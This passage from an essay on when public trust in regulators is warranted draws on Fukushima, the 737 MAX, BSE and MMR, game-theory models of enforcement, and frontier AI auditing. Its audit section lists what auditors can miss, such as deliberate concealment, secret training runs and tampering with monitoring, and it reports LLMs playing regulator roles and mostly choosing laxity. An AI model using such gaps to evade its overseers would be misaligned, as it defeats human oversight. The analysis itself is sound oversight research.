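The regulators' past assurances that the plants were safe also made it harder for them to act, because a tough new rule would have implied that the plants were not safe enough. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, began updating its disaster guidelines in 2006 but feared that new precautions would worry residents who had often heard that nuclear power was safe. The update was unfinished when the accident happened. In the parliamentary commission's survey of evacuees, fewer than 10% said that anyone had ever told them an accident was possible.

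In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) outside the ministry (World Nuclear News, *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*). An IAEA team that visited in 2016 welcomed the NRA as independent and transparent, but the team's leader complained that inspectors still were not free to go wherever they wanted. A Japanese regulator who helped the team said the 2007 reviewers had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it, according to Claims Journal (2016). The 2007 review was too generous about independence, but it had found a real weakness in inspections.

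Another IAEA team visited in early 2026 and saw a "highly independent regulator", according to a statement by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna. Events that year showed that a company can still deceive an independent regulator. Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, idle since 2011, and had to estimate the strongest shaking an earthquake could cause there. The NRA accepted the company's figure in September 2023 after a nine-year review, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). In January 2026 Chubu admitted that its staff might have picked favorable data.

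Outside lawyers then examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes the main method. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquakes and chosen the one closest to the average, but its employees had first chosen the earthquake they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. If the NRA had checked only those 20, it would have found the company's calculations correct. To catch the fraud, its staff would have needed to see every simulation Chubu had run, or to run their own.

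Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The company's president and chairman resigned. By December the NRA's secretariat had rated the fraud at the most serious of four levels, according to Japanese media reports cited in 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

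The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an American airliner before it can carry passengers. For decades, aviation authorities elsewhere largely relied on FAA approval and did only limited checks of their own. This was reasonable because flying had become very safe. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and two months later a Malaysian airline was flying passengers in it.

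One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the most detailed account of the FAA's part. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to employees on Boeing's payroll who were supposed to represent the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

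Some of the FAA's representatives had information that the agency needed. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to the plan. Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

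In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Hours later, the FAA let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

The committee's staff also blamed the FAA's managers, who had sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry and 49% believed nobody would address safety concerns.

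Boeing and the FAA replied that the certification had followed the rules. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's chief, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could be improved. Delegation also has a practical defense, since the FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees. But if the plane did comply with the rules, the rules were inadequate, and the need to delegate doesn't excuse the FAA's failure to find out what its representatives knew.

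Trust in the FAA broke down faster abroad than at home. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did.

Foreign authorities then took a larger part in deciding when the MAX could return. American, Canadian, Brazilian and European officials met in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposed pilot training, as Good Morning America reported. The European regulator did its own review of the redesigned plane and cleared it about two months after the FAA. Foreign regulators' earlier reliance on the FAA had made the plane look more thoroughly checked than it was. If twenty countries accept one agency's judgement,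 their twenty approvals give a passenger little more evidence than one would.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, and also listed the FAA's ineffective oversight of the company's manufacturing as a contributing factor.

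### Does trust make people take fewer precautions?

Passengers on the 737 MAX could have done little to protect themselves even if they had distrusted the FAA. People who live near a river or a nuclear plant, by contrast, can store food, buy insurance or plan an escape route, but they may not bother if they trust the authorities to keep them safe.

In *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk* (2011), Teun Terpstra analyzed questionnaires from about 1,070 people in three flood-prone Dutch communities. Residents who trusted public flood protection more thought a flood was less likely and felt less dread about it. Those who thought a flood was less likely, or who felt less dread, also tended to have weaker intentions to prepare.

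An indirect effect like this is usually small. Suppose that one standard deviation more trust lowers dread by 0.3 standard deviations, and that one standard deviation more dread raises the intention to prepare by 0.3. One standard deviation more trust then lowers the intention by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations through dread. These numbers are invented, but they are similar in size to the correlations between trust and perceived risk in other surveys. Terpstra also measured intentions, not actual preparations, and questioned people only once. The results therefore fit the idea that trust makes people less careful, but don't prove it.

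Taking fewer precautions is sometimes sensible. The Dutch government long required the dikes protecting the most populous part of the coast to withstand a storm expected about once in 10,000 years. Suppose sandbags and a pump would save a household €5,000 in a flood. If the yearly chance of a flood really is 1 in 10,000, they are worth 50 cents a year, and the household is right not to buy them. If the dikes are in bad repair and the real chance is 1 in 100, the sandbags and pump are worth €50 a year, but a household that trusts the authorities still won't buy them.

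Gisela Wachinger, Ortwin Renn and colleagues reviewed studies of floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards in *The Risk Perception Paradox* (2013). They found that trust in authorities and personal experience influenced perceived risk more than factors such as age, education or media coverage. But people who saw a high risk often failed to prepare for it. Some left preparation to the authorities, some did not know what to do or could not afford it, and others thought the benefits of living in the area outweighed the danger.

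So trust can lead people to take fewer precautions even when they know that a danger is serious, but distrust does not ensure that they prepare. Trust can also help in an emergency, because people who trust officials are presumably more likely to evacuate when told to. The evidence that trust weakens self-protection is plausible but modest. The Nuclear Safety Commission's behaviour is more troubling, because its own officials held back precautions to avoid disturbing people's trust.

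### Britain's agriculture ministry and mad cow disease

British regulators used to work closely with industry, mostly in private, and the public didn't seem to mind. In a 1979 survey cited in Löfstedt (2004), *Risk Communication and Management in the Twenty-First Century*, only 4% of British respondents thought it was improper for a regulator to collaborate closely with industry.

In 1986 government vets identified a new fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and supporting farmers. In 1989 an expert group led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In 1990 the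 agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

Löfstedt notes that ministers kept reassuring the public even after BSE had begun to cross species barriers. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has since killed 178 people in the UK.

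Lord Phillips's official *BSE Inquiry* (2000) did not fully accept the obvious explanation that the ministry's two roles conflicted. It concluded that the ministry had not favored farmers at the expense of consumers and that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction.

This did practical harm as well as damaging trust. In 1989 the government had banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. But it did not properly explain to the people who had to carry out and enforce the ban what the possible danger was. A slaughterhouse worker who keeps hearing that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to be careful about removing every piece of spinal cord.

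The government moved responsibility for food safety from the ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, and abolished the ministry in 2001. The agency has no responsibility for supporting farmers, can publish its advice to ministers, and holds its board meetings in public.

BSE probably reduced public trust, but it is difficult to tell by how much. Löfstedt reports that trust in British policymakers fell from 39% to 22% between 1974 and 1996, and considers regulatory scandals the most important reason for such declines across Europe. But most of that period came before the 1996 announcement. Broader causes also contributed, since trust in policymakers fell even further in Sweden, from 65% in 1968 to 30% in 1999, without a comparable BSE crisis.

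Löfstedt thought British regulators were highly unlikely to regain the trust they had enjoyed before BSE. However, the Food Standards Agency has done reasonably well. In its 2020 *Food and You 2* survey, roughly three-quarters of respondents who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job. This figure does not show that the new arrangements raised trust, because it leaves out people who knew nothing about the agency and nobody asked the same question about the old ministry.

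It also isn't evidence that the agency performs well. Ireland's food authority, not the agency, found horsemeat in supermarket beefburgers in January 2013. Public board meetings let people see how the agency makes decisions, but they cannot reveal a fraud the agency has missed.

### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the start of the problems to the MMR vaccine. The paper had no comparison group and did not claim to prove a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines instead of the combined one.

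The Department of Health and its expert advisers correctly said that the MMR vaccine was safe and that separate injections would leave children unprotected for longer. In a Danish study of more than 537,000 children, published in 2002, vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated ones.

Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers (2003) surveyed the British public during the vaccine controversy for *Towards a Better Map*. About half of respondents thought the evidence was equally strong on both sides, and only 23% knew that most of it favored the vaccine. News reports often gave both sides similar space, which made the profession look evenly divided when only a few of its members dissented.

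In 1995–96, 92% of children in England had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday. By 2003–04, only 80% had. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles since 1992.

BSE may have made the scare worse, since ministers who had been wrong about beef were asking parents to believe them about vaccines. Löfstedt thinks low trust helps explain why so many food and health scares took hold in Britain. He also blames greater openness, because people who no longer rely on regulators must judge competing experts for themselves and may be swayed by charisma or looks. But vaccination coverage was still 91% in 1997–98, well after the BSE announcement, so if BSE contributed, it did so by making people more receptive to Wakefield's claims rather than by turning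 them against vaccines directly.

The worst institutional failures were outside the government. Wakefield had not told *The Lancet* that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers were funding some of his work. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, twelve years after publishing it, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off the medical register the same year.

The health authorities had a record that might have reassured parents. In 1992 they had stopped using two brands of MMR vaccine because one component occasionally caused a mild form of meningitis, which showed that they would act on a real problem with a vaccine. This was better evidence than any politician's assurance, but few parents can have known about it.

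Coverage recovered slowly. After a measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012–13, health officials ran a campaign to vaccinate older children who had missed out. By 2013–14, 93% of two-year-olds in England had received the vaccine.

### Which mistake is easier to notice?

Misplaced trust can last a long time because a bad regulator often looks like a good one. Suppose a regulator's negligence creates a 5% chance of a major accident each year. The chance of going ten years without one is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. NISA had existed for ten years when the tsunami came, and until then its defenders could point to the lack of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima.

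Misplaced distrust starts to do harm sooner than misplaced trust. A child who misses a vaccination is unprotected from that day, and officials could see coverage falling year by year. But the largest outbreaks came a decade or more after Wakefield's paper.

Distrust can also cause harm that is hard to see. If people refuse a safe technology altogether, there is never a record of its use to show that it was safe, and nobody can identify the people it would have helped. The MMR scare was comparatively easy to correct because most parents kept vaccinating and researchers could study their children.

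These differences don't show whether too much trust is worse than too little. Three of the four cases here involve too much trust, but that reflects how they were chosen. Governments hold inquiries after disasters and rarely investigate a regulator whose negligence happened to do no harm. For the same reason, we can't tell from Fukushima how often regulators fail when they sit inside a ministry that promotes the industry they regulate. That would require comparing all such regulators, including those with good records, with independent ones.

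The cases also cannot show which defect mattered most, since NISA was under a ministry with a conflict of interest, had weak expertise and was secretive, all at the same time. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes ignored warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The cases do show that widespread trust, approval by foreign experts and a good accident record can all coexist with serious failings, and that people can harm their children by rejecting sound advice.

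## Why should trust depend on performance?

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator kept the public's trust without doing its job properly. Thorough inspections are expensive and strict orders annoy the industry, so a regulator that people will trust anyway has little to gain from either. Warranted trust gives a regulator its own reason to do its work, because people would stop trusting it if it didn't.

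The argument holds only if people notice poor oversight and the regulator cares about losing their trust. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much poor oversight people must notice and how much the regulator must have at stake.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between one user, one AI developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system. The developer decides whether to pay extra to make the system safe, and the regulator decides whether to pay for proper enforcement. The regulator receives funding only if the user adopts the system, as might happen if the money came from a tax on AI sales. A regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer but does not take the product off the market.

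The table shows what each player earns when the user trusts the system. The numbers come from the paper's simulations with cheap enforcement, except for the user's loss from an unsafe product, which is illustrative.

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
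| Unsafe | Lax | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user does not trust the system, nobody earns anything, and a careful developer or regulator still pays its costs of 0.5.

The regulator does better by being lax, whatever developers and users do. Larger fines for developers don't help, because a lax regulator never imposes them. Developers therefore have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe product if it is still useful to them and avoid it otherwise.

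Members of each group in the model copy others in the group who earn more, so laxity spreads among regulators without anyone having to reason their way to it. This describes private audit firms competing for business better than it describes a country's only nuclear regulator, which has no rivals to copy.

If a government pays regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers, regulators earn less as enforcement succeeds, because there are fewer unsafe developers left to catch. In one set of simulations, each catch earned the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishing the developer, and enforcement cost 0.5. If all users trust the system, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. When fewer are, regulators stop checking, unsafe developers come back, and the cycle starts again.

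Alalawi and colleagues had more success with conditional trust, where users adopt the system only if the regulator has a good reputation. The model assumes this reputation is public and accurate. A lax regulator now earns 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces the rules on a safe developer still earns 3.5. Once everybody behaves well, nobody gains by changing, as long as the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. In the simulations with cheap enforcement, conditional trust led to safe products and effective regulation.

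Conditional trust failed when enforcement cost 5, because the regulator's funding was only 4 and enforcement lost money even if every user rewarded it. Conditional trust could also make users worse off. If an unsafe product was still worth having, users who insisted on an effective regulator went without the product and gained no safety in exchange.

High costs are a realistic worry for AI regulators, because testing the most advanced models takes a lot of computing power and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay to build this capacity, which would lower the regulator's costs.

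### How many people have to pay attention?

The conditional users in this model always know whether the regulator is effective. A simplified version, which is not in the paper, shows what happens when they often don't.

Suppose a regulator gains *b* when everyone trusts it and loses *c* by enforcing the rules properly. If people trust it no matter what, it gets *b* − *c* if it enforces them properly and *b* if it is lax, so laxity is always the better choice for it.

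Now suppose that a share *q* of people trust only an effective regulator, and that they notice laxity with probability *d*. The rest still trust it regardless. A lax regulator then earns *b*(1 − *qd*) on average. Enforcement pays better when *b* − *c* is larger than this, which simplifies to

*q* × *d* × *b* > *c*

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, the regulator has enough reason to enforce only if more than 30% of people trust conditionally, assuming they always notice laxity. If they notice it half the time, the share must exceed 60%. If they notice it less than 30% of the time, the regulator has too little reason to enforce even if everyone trusts conditionally.

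The product *qd* is the trust a regulator expects to lose by becoming lax. In the two invented publics from the beginning, 80% of public A trusted a good body and 75% trusted a bad one, compared with 60% and 15% of public B. In A, a lax regulator loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, much less than the 3 it saves, so it is better off being lax. In B, it would lose 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so it is better off enforcing the rules. Public A therefore gets worse regulation, even though more of its members trust the regulator.

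People who never trust any regulator have the same effect on its choices as people who always do, because neither group reacts to what it does. A country could therefore be very cynical and still give its regulators hardly any reason to perform.

Wrong suspicions also weaken the incentive to enforce. If conditional trusters mistake an effective regulator for a lax one with probability *f*, the regulator gains from enforcing only when *q*(*d* − *f*)*b* > *c*. If they notice real laxity half the time, wrongly suspecting an effective regulator 10% of the time raises the share of conditional trusters needed from 60% to 75%. At 20%, no share is enough. During the MMR scare, health authorities lost some parents' trust even though their advice was sound. If the public often did this, officials would learn that good work doesn't protect them.

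The threat of losing trust is stronger if trust returns slowly. Suppose laxity comes to light only 10% of the time. Losing one year's trust is then too small a threat to deter it, since the expected loss is only 1 even with *q* = 1. But if conditional trusters withhold their trust for five years after a discovery, the expected loss is five times as large, and a share above 60% is enough to deter laxity. This assumes that the people running the regulator care about all five years, and a director who plans to leave next spring may not.

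The inequality also leaves out conscience. Many inspectors would do the job properly even if nobody were watching, which in effect lowers *c*. So the calculation is most useful for a body whose motives outsiders have reason to doubt, such as an auditor that hopes its client will hire it again.

### Can journalists do the checking?

Most people will not investigate a regulator themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends the game by adding a "commentariat" of journalists and other commentators, who tell users whether to adopt an AI system. A commentator can pay to investigate or guess. Correct advice improves a commentator's reputation and wrong advice damages it.

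If all users follow the advice, an investigation is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. In the paper's examples, a guess is wrong half the time and the penalty is 1. Almost any reward for accuracy is then enough when an investigation costs 0.5, but the reward must exceed 9 when it costs 5. In simulations with expensive investigations and little reputation at stake, factual reporting collapsed and more developers built unsafe products.

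The outcome also depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they reliably expose unsafe developers, developers make safe products even under a lax regulator, so regulators stop enforcing. If the commentators expose lax regulators instead, regulators have a reason to enforce, much as in the original game.

The first arrangement would be risky for advanced AI, even though it sounds cheaper. A reporter can find out that an agency has half the inspectors it needs or that a developer ignored the agency's requests, but probably can't test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If regulators relaxed because the press seemed to have developers under control, there might be nobody looking for the dangers that journalists can't see.

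Researchers have also had language models play these games, because the models may partly imitate human decisions. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the three original roles to OpenAI's GPT-4o and then to Mistral Large. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large's players. The users refused to trust, the developers ignored safety and the regulators were lax, even when enforcement was cheap.

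The two models also differed in ten-round games. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first, then less and less. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and later recovered.

In the game with commentators, both models mostly chose laxity when they played the regulator. This is weak evidence about real regulators, because a model could choose laxity just by picking the bigger number. Balabanova and colleagues print a sample of the instructions, which neutrally labels the choices "Option A" and "Option B" and gives the regulator a higher number for laxity in every case.

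Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model profoundly affects the results, and suggest that training data may explain some of the differences. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might play differently. The experiments are a reasonable way to study how AI agents would behave if someone gave them a role in regulation, but they add very little to the original mathematics as evidence about citizens or officials.

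### Watchful trust

Surveys of people who deal with regulators for a living provide better evidence. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, summarise a European project on food safety, finance and data protection in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. The researchers approached 8,195 politicians, civil servants, company managers and representatives of interest groups between December 2020 and March 2021, and 1,484 (18%) replied.

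The survey measured trust and distrust separately, and treated distrust as watchfulness, or staying alert to anything the regulator might do that would harm you. This approach makes sense for people who cannot avoid the regulator. A food company that distrusts a supplier can find another one, but if it distrusts the food safety agency, it can only watch the agency closely.

*Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, 2024) used 752 of the replies and found that high trust and high distrust can exist together, with only a limited negative correlation between the two. People who thought a regulator was trustworthy tended to trust it, but perceived trustworthiness had little or no connection with how watchful they were. Maggetti and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Respondents rated regulators lower on benevolence than on ability or integrity,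 so they may have believed that a regulator was competent and honest but not that it would look after their interests.

This combination of high trust and continued checking is called watchful trust. In *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (2025), Verhoest and colleagues compared it with "good-faith trust", which is high trust with low distrust. Watchful trust among the people and organisations involved in regulation was associated with higher ratings of the regulation's performance. But good-faith trust was associated with greater legitimacy, meaning that people accepted how the regulator made its decisions, and high watchfulness was associated with less legitimacy.

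Maggetti and colleagues interpret the first result using reasoning similar to the game's. Regulators who know they are being watched have an incentive to perform well, whereas blind trust can lead to regulatory capture. They recommend seeking the best mix of trust and watchfulness rather than the most trust possible.

The survey is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it. "Performance" here means how well respondents thought the system worked, and the same respondents reported their trust. Nobody compared their answers with the number of food poisonings or data leaks. Causation could also run the other way, because companies have more reason to watch a regulator that enforces its rules. This could be true of legitimacy too, since people who already think a procedure is unfair will probably watch it more closely.

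The people studied were also insiders. A bank's compliance manager is paid to follow what the financial regulator does, while most of the bank's customers couldn't name it. The findings support the idea that informed groups can trust a regulator and check on it at the same time, but they are much weaker evidence about whether ordinary citizens do so.

*Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2025), which reports an experiment with citizens in six countries, is less encouraging for the theory. The effects of enforcement style varied by country and type of regulation, and a more accommodating style made no discernible difference to trust. The researchers conclude that public trust depends less on tough enforcement than they had expected. Tougher enforcement isn't necessarily more effective, though, since an inspector who patiently explains a rule may get better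 results than one who hands out fines. The experiment therefore doesn't show that citizens would go on trusting a regulator they knew to be failing, but it is a reason not to assume that they follow enforcement closely.

### Critical trust

Research on the British public suggests that many people have at least the attitude that watchful trust requires. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked about government regulation of five different risks. People's answers were surprisingly similar across the risks, and two dimensions described them best. One was general trust, which combined views about competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out risk policy.

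If reliance and doubt are separate dimensions, someone can score high on both. Researchers use the term critical trust for roughly this combination, in which people are willing to rely on an institution while doubting some of what it does. *Critical trust* (Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2004) examines what people thought of health and safety regulators. It argues that their views were often ambiguous and contradictory, especially when they knew little about the regulator, and so cannot be reduced to trusting or not trusting. People's reservations included petty rules, too little funding and a tendency to react only after something had gone wrong.

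Critical trust resembles watchful trust, but someone can be sceptical about a regulator for years without ever looking at what it does. In the inequality, scepticism might raise *q*, the share of people prepared to withdraw their trust, but it doesn't raise *d*, the chance that anyone notices a reason to. Vague scepticism that never changes with the evidence doesn't raise *q* either.

A sceptical citizen has little reason to investigate a regulator. Reading inspection reports takes hours, and one person withdrawing their trust has no noticeable effect on a national regulator. If everyone leaves the checking to others, the regulator can be lax even when millions of citizens are sceptical.

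### Building distrust into institutions

Democracies deal with this problem partly by giving some people the job of distrusting officials. Elections, courts and separate powers are designed on the assumption that officials may behave badly, so people can more safely trust those officials. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the "paradox of democracy." The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of a jury. Using twelve jurors instead of one allows for the possibility that some are corrupt, without accusing any particular juror.

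If each auditor has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a system that relies on one auditor fails 10% of the time. A system with three auditors who decide by majority fails only if at least two are corrupt, which happens 2.8% of the time if their corruption is independent. But if all three hope for more work from the same developer, the two extra auditors may add almost no protection.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) applies these ideas to the people who oversee AI. Some of them work with a system directly, such as a doctor who decides whether to follow its diagnosis, and others review it afterwards, such as an auditor. Laux worries that either kind may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives, and proposes six principles to guard against this.

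| Principle | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the overseers can do the job | People disagree about what counts as success, for example on fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Developers change auditors from time to time | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
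| Limited competence of institutions | No single institution holds all the power | Some power may go to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal decisions or go to court | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Overseers disclose their methods and results | Laypeople may not understand them |

Laux expects all six to improve incentives. Their effect on skill is less certain, and rotating auditors may reduce it. Such a rule can easily miss its purpose. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems. Laux accepts that this might guard against bad motives. But if the aim was better judgement, he argues, the proposal should have required a third person, because two are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out.

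He also suggests that competition between oversight providers could help, since rivals would have a reason to expose each other's weaknesses. That seems right only if someone other than the developer chooses the provider.

Institutional distrust helps because the public no longer has to monitor the regulator alone. A citizen may know nothing about an AI regulator's methods but know that a court can overturn its decisions and that a legislative committee can demand its files. These bodies make it more likely that somebody notices when the regulator is lax. Her trust still depends on performance, but she relies on others to tell her about it. She then has to judge whether those others are reliable, and at some point the checking has to stop. An obvious place to stop is where several checkers with different interests agree, since a failing regulator will find it harder to satisfy a court, a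 newspaper and an opposition party together than any one of them alone.

### Does constant checking destroy trust?

Someone who reads a friend's messages every night to make sure he is loyal may lose the friend. Checking can show him that you suspect him, and if you check everything he does, it is unclear why you would still need to trust him. The evidence that watchfulness is associated with lower legitimacy gives this objection some support.

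It could also backfire on the regulator's staff. Suppose their conscience is worth 2 to them, so they enforce the rules when *qdb* + 2 > *c*. With *c* = 3 and *qdb* = 1.5, they enforce them. If the government then adds intrusive checks that raise *qdb* to 2 but annoy the staff so much that conscience is worth only 0.5, the total falls from 3.5 to 2.5 and they stop. The numbers are invented, but any manager who has seen people work only toward the targets will recognise the problem. The analysis of 752 replies cannot rule it out, because Verhoest and colleagues left out the regulators' own staff.

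That analysis does show that checking and trust are compatible, since many of the people who watched regulators closely also trusted them. Trust is still needed because nobody can check everything. If a legislative committee examines one in twenty of an institute's evaluations, the public depends on the institute's honesty for the other nineteen.

Economists have had a similar argument about trust and regulation in general. According to *Regulation, Trust and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Calveras, Ganuza and Gómez, 2026), the dominant view is that societies with more regulation have less trust. In their model, however, trust and enforcement can strengthen each other under plausible circumstances. The paper is about rules in society at large, so it only suggests that the same may be true of checks on a regulator.

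The objection is stronger against *constant* checking, which the argument for conditional trust doesn't need. In the worked example, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, suppose that 80% of people would withdraw their trust from a lax regulator. Checks that uncover laxity 40% of the time are enough, because 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, which exceeds *c*. More checks might still catch honest mistakes, which could justify them when a mistake would be catastrophic. But they would no longer change whether the regulator prefers to do its job, and they might reduce its legitimacy.

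## What makes an oversight body deserve trust?

An oversight body protects people from a dangerous AI model only if it discovers the danger, feels free to report it, does so honestly, and can act on it. No body manages this every time, so it also has to find and correct its mistakes to avoid repeating them.

Several features guard against these failures. Expertise and access help a body find dangers. Independence leaves it free to report them, and a duty to publish makes them harder to conceal. Legal powers let it act on what it finds. Outside review, which depends on published findings, helps it correct its mistakes.

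A serious weakness in one feature can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose an institute detects 90% of dangerous models and reports 90% of those to the government, but the government stops only 20% of the reported models. Then only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%, of dangerous models are stopped. Perfect detection would raise this only to 18%, whereas stopping 60% of the reported models would raise it to 49%.

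### Expertise and access

To deserve trust, an oversight body needs people who understand the technology and have access to it. Japan's nuclear regulator lacked expertise before Fukushima. The US aviation regulator had engineers but missed a crucial change to Boeing's software.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how much an AI auditor has to see. Auditors with "black-box" access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while those with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings. They should also test versions without the usual safeguards to learn what the model could do if those failed. They need documents, staff interviews, and records of how the company used its computing power, which can reveal that it trained a model nobody mentioned.

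The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
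| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier AI and, soon, moderate assurance for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

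Some evidence suggests that outside experts catch safety problems that companies miss. British and American government institutes have found such problems before a model's release, and the developers then fixed them. But a list of the problems found can't show how many the testers overlooked.

Access creates a security risk, because an auditor who can copy a model can also leak it. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers. Finding enough auditors is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 500 companies in the country's wider AI assurance market, but a firm that checks hiring software for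 bias may be unable to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Governments also struggle to match what AI companies pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre, which could compete for the same recruits more easily than an ordinary government office.

### Experts from the firms they judge

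Many of the people who understand an industry have worked in it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. In January 2026 it got a new chair who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest of those firms. *A New Day at the PCAOB*, a commentary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the board's new appointments as a shift toward industry-friendly priorities.

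AI oversight has the same problem. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. According to the news site The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. An outsider can't easily tell whether the employees' money makes AVERI sympathetic to the companies or shows that insiders who know about problems want somebody to look into them.

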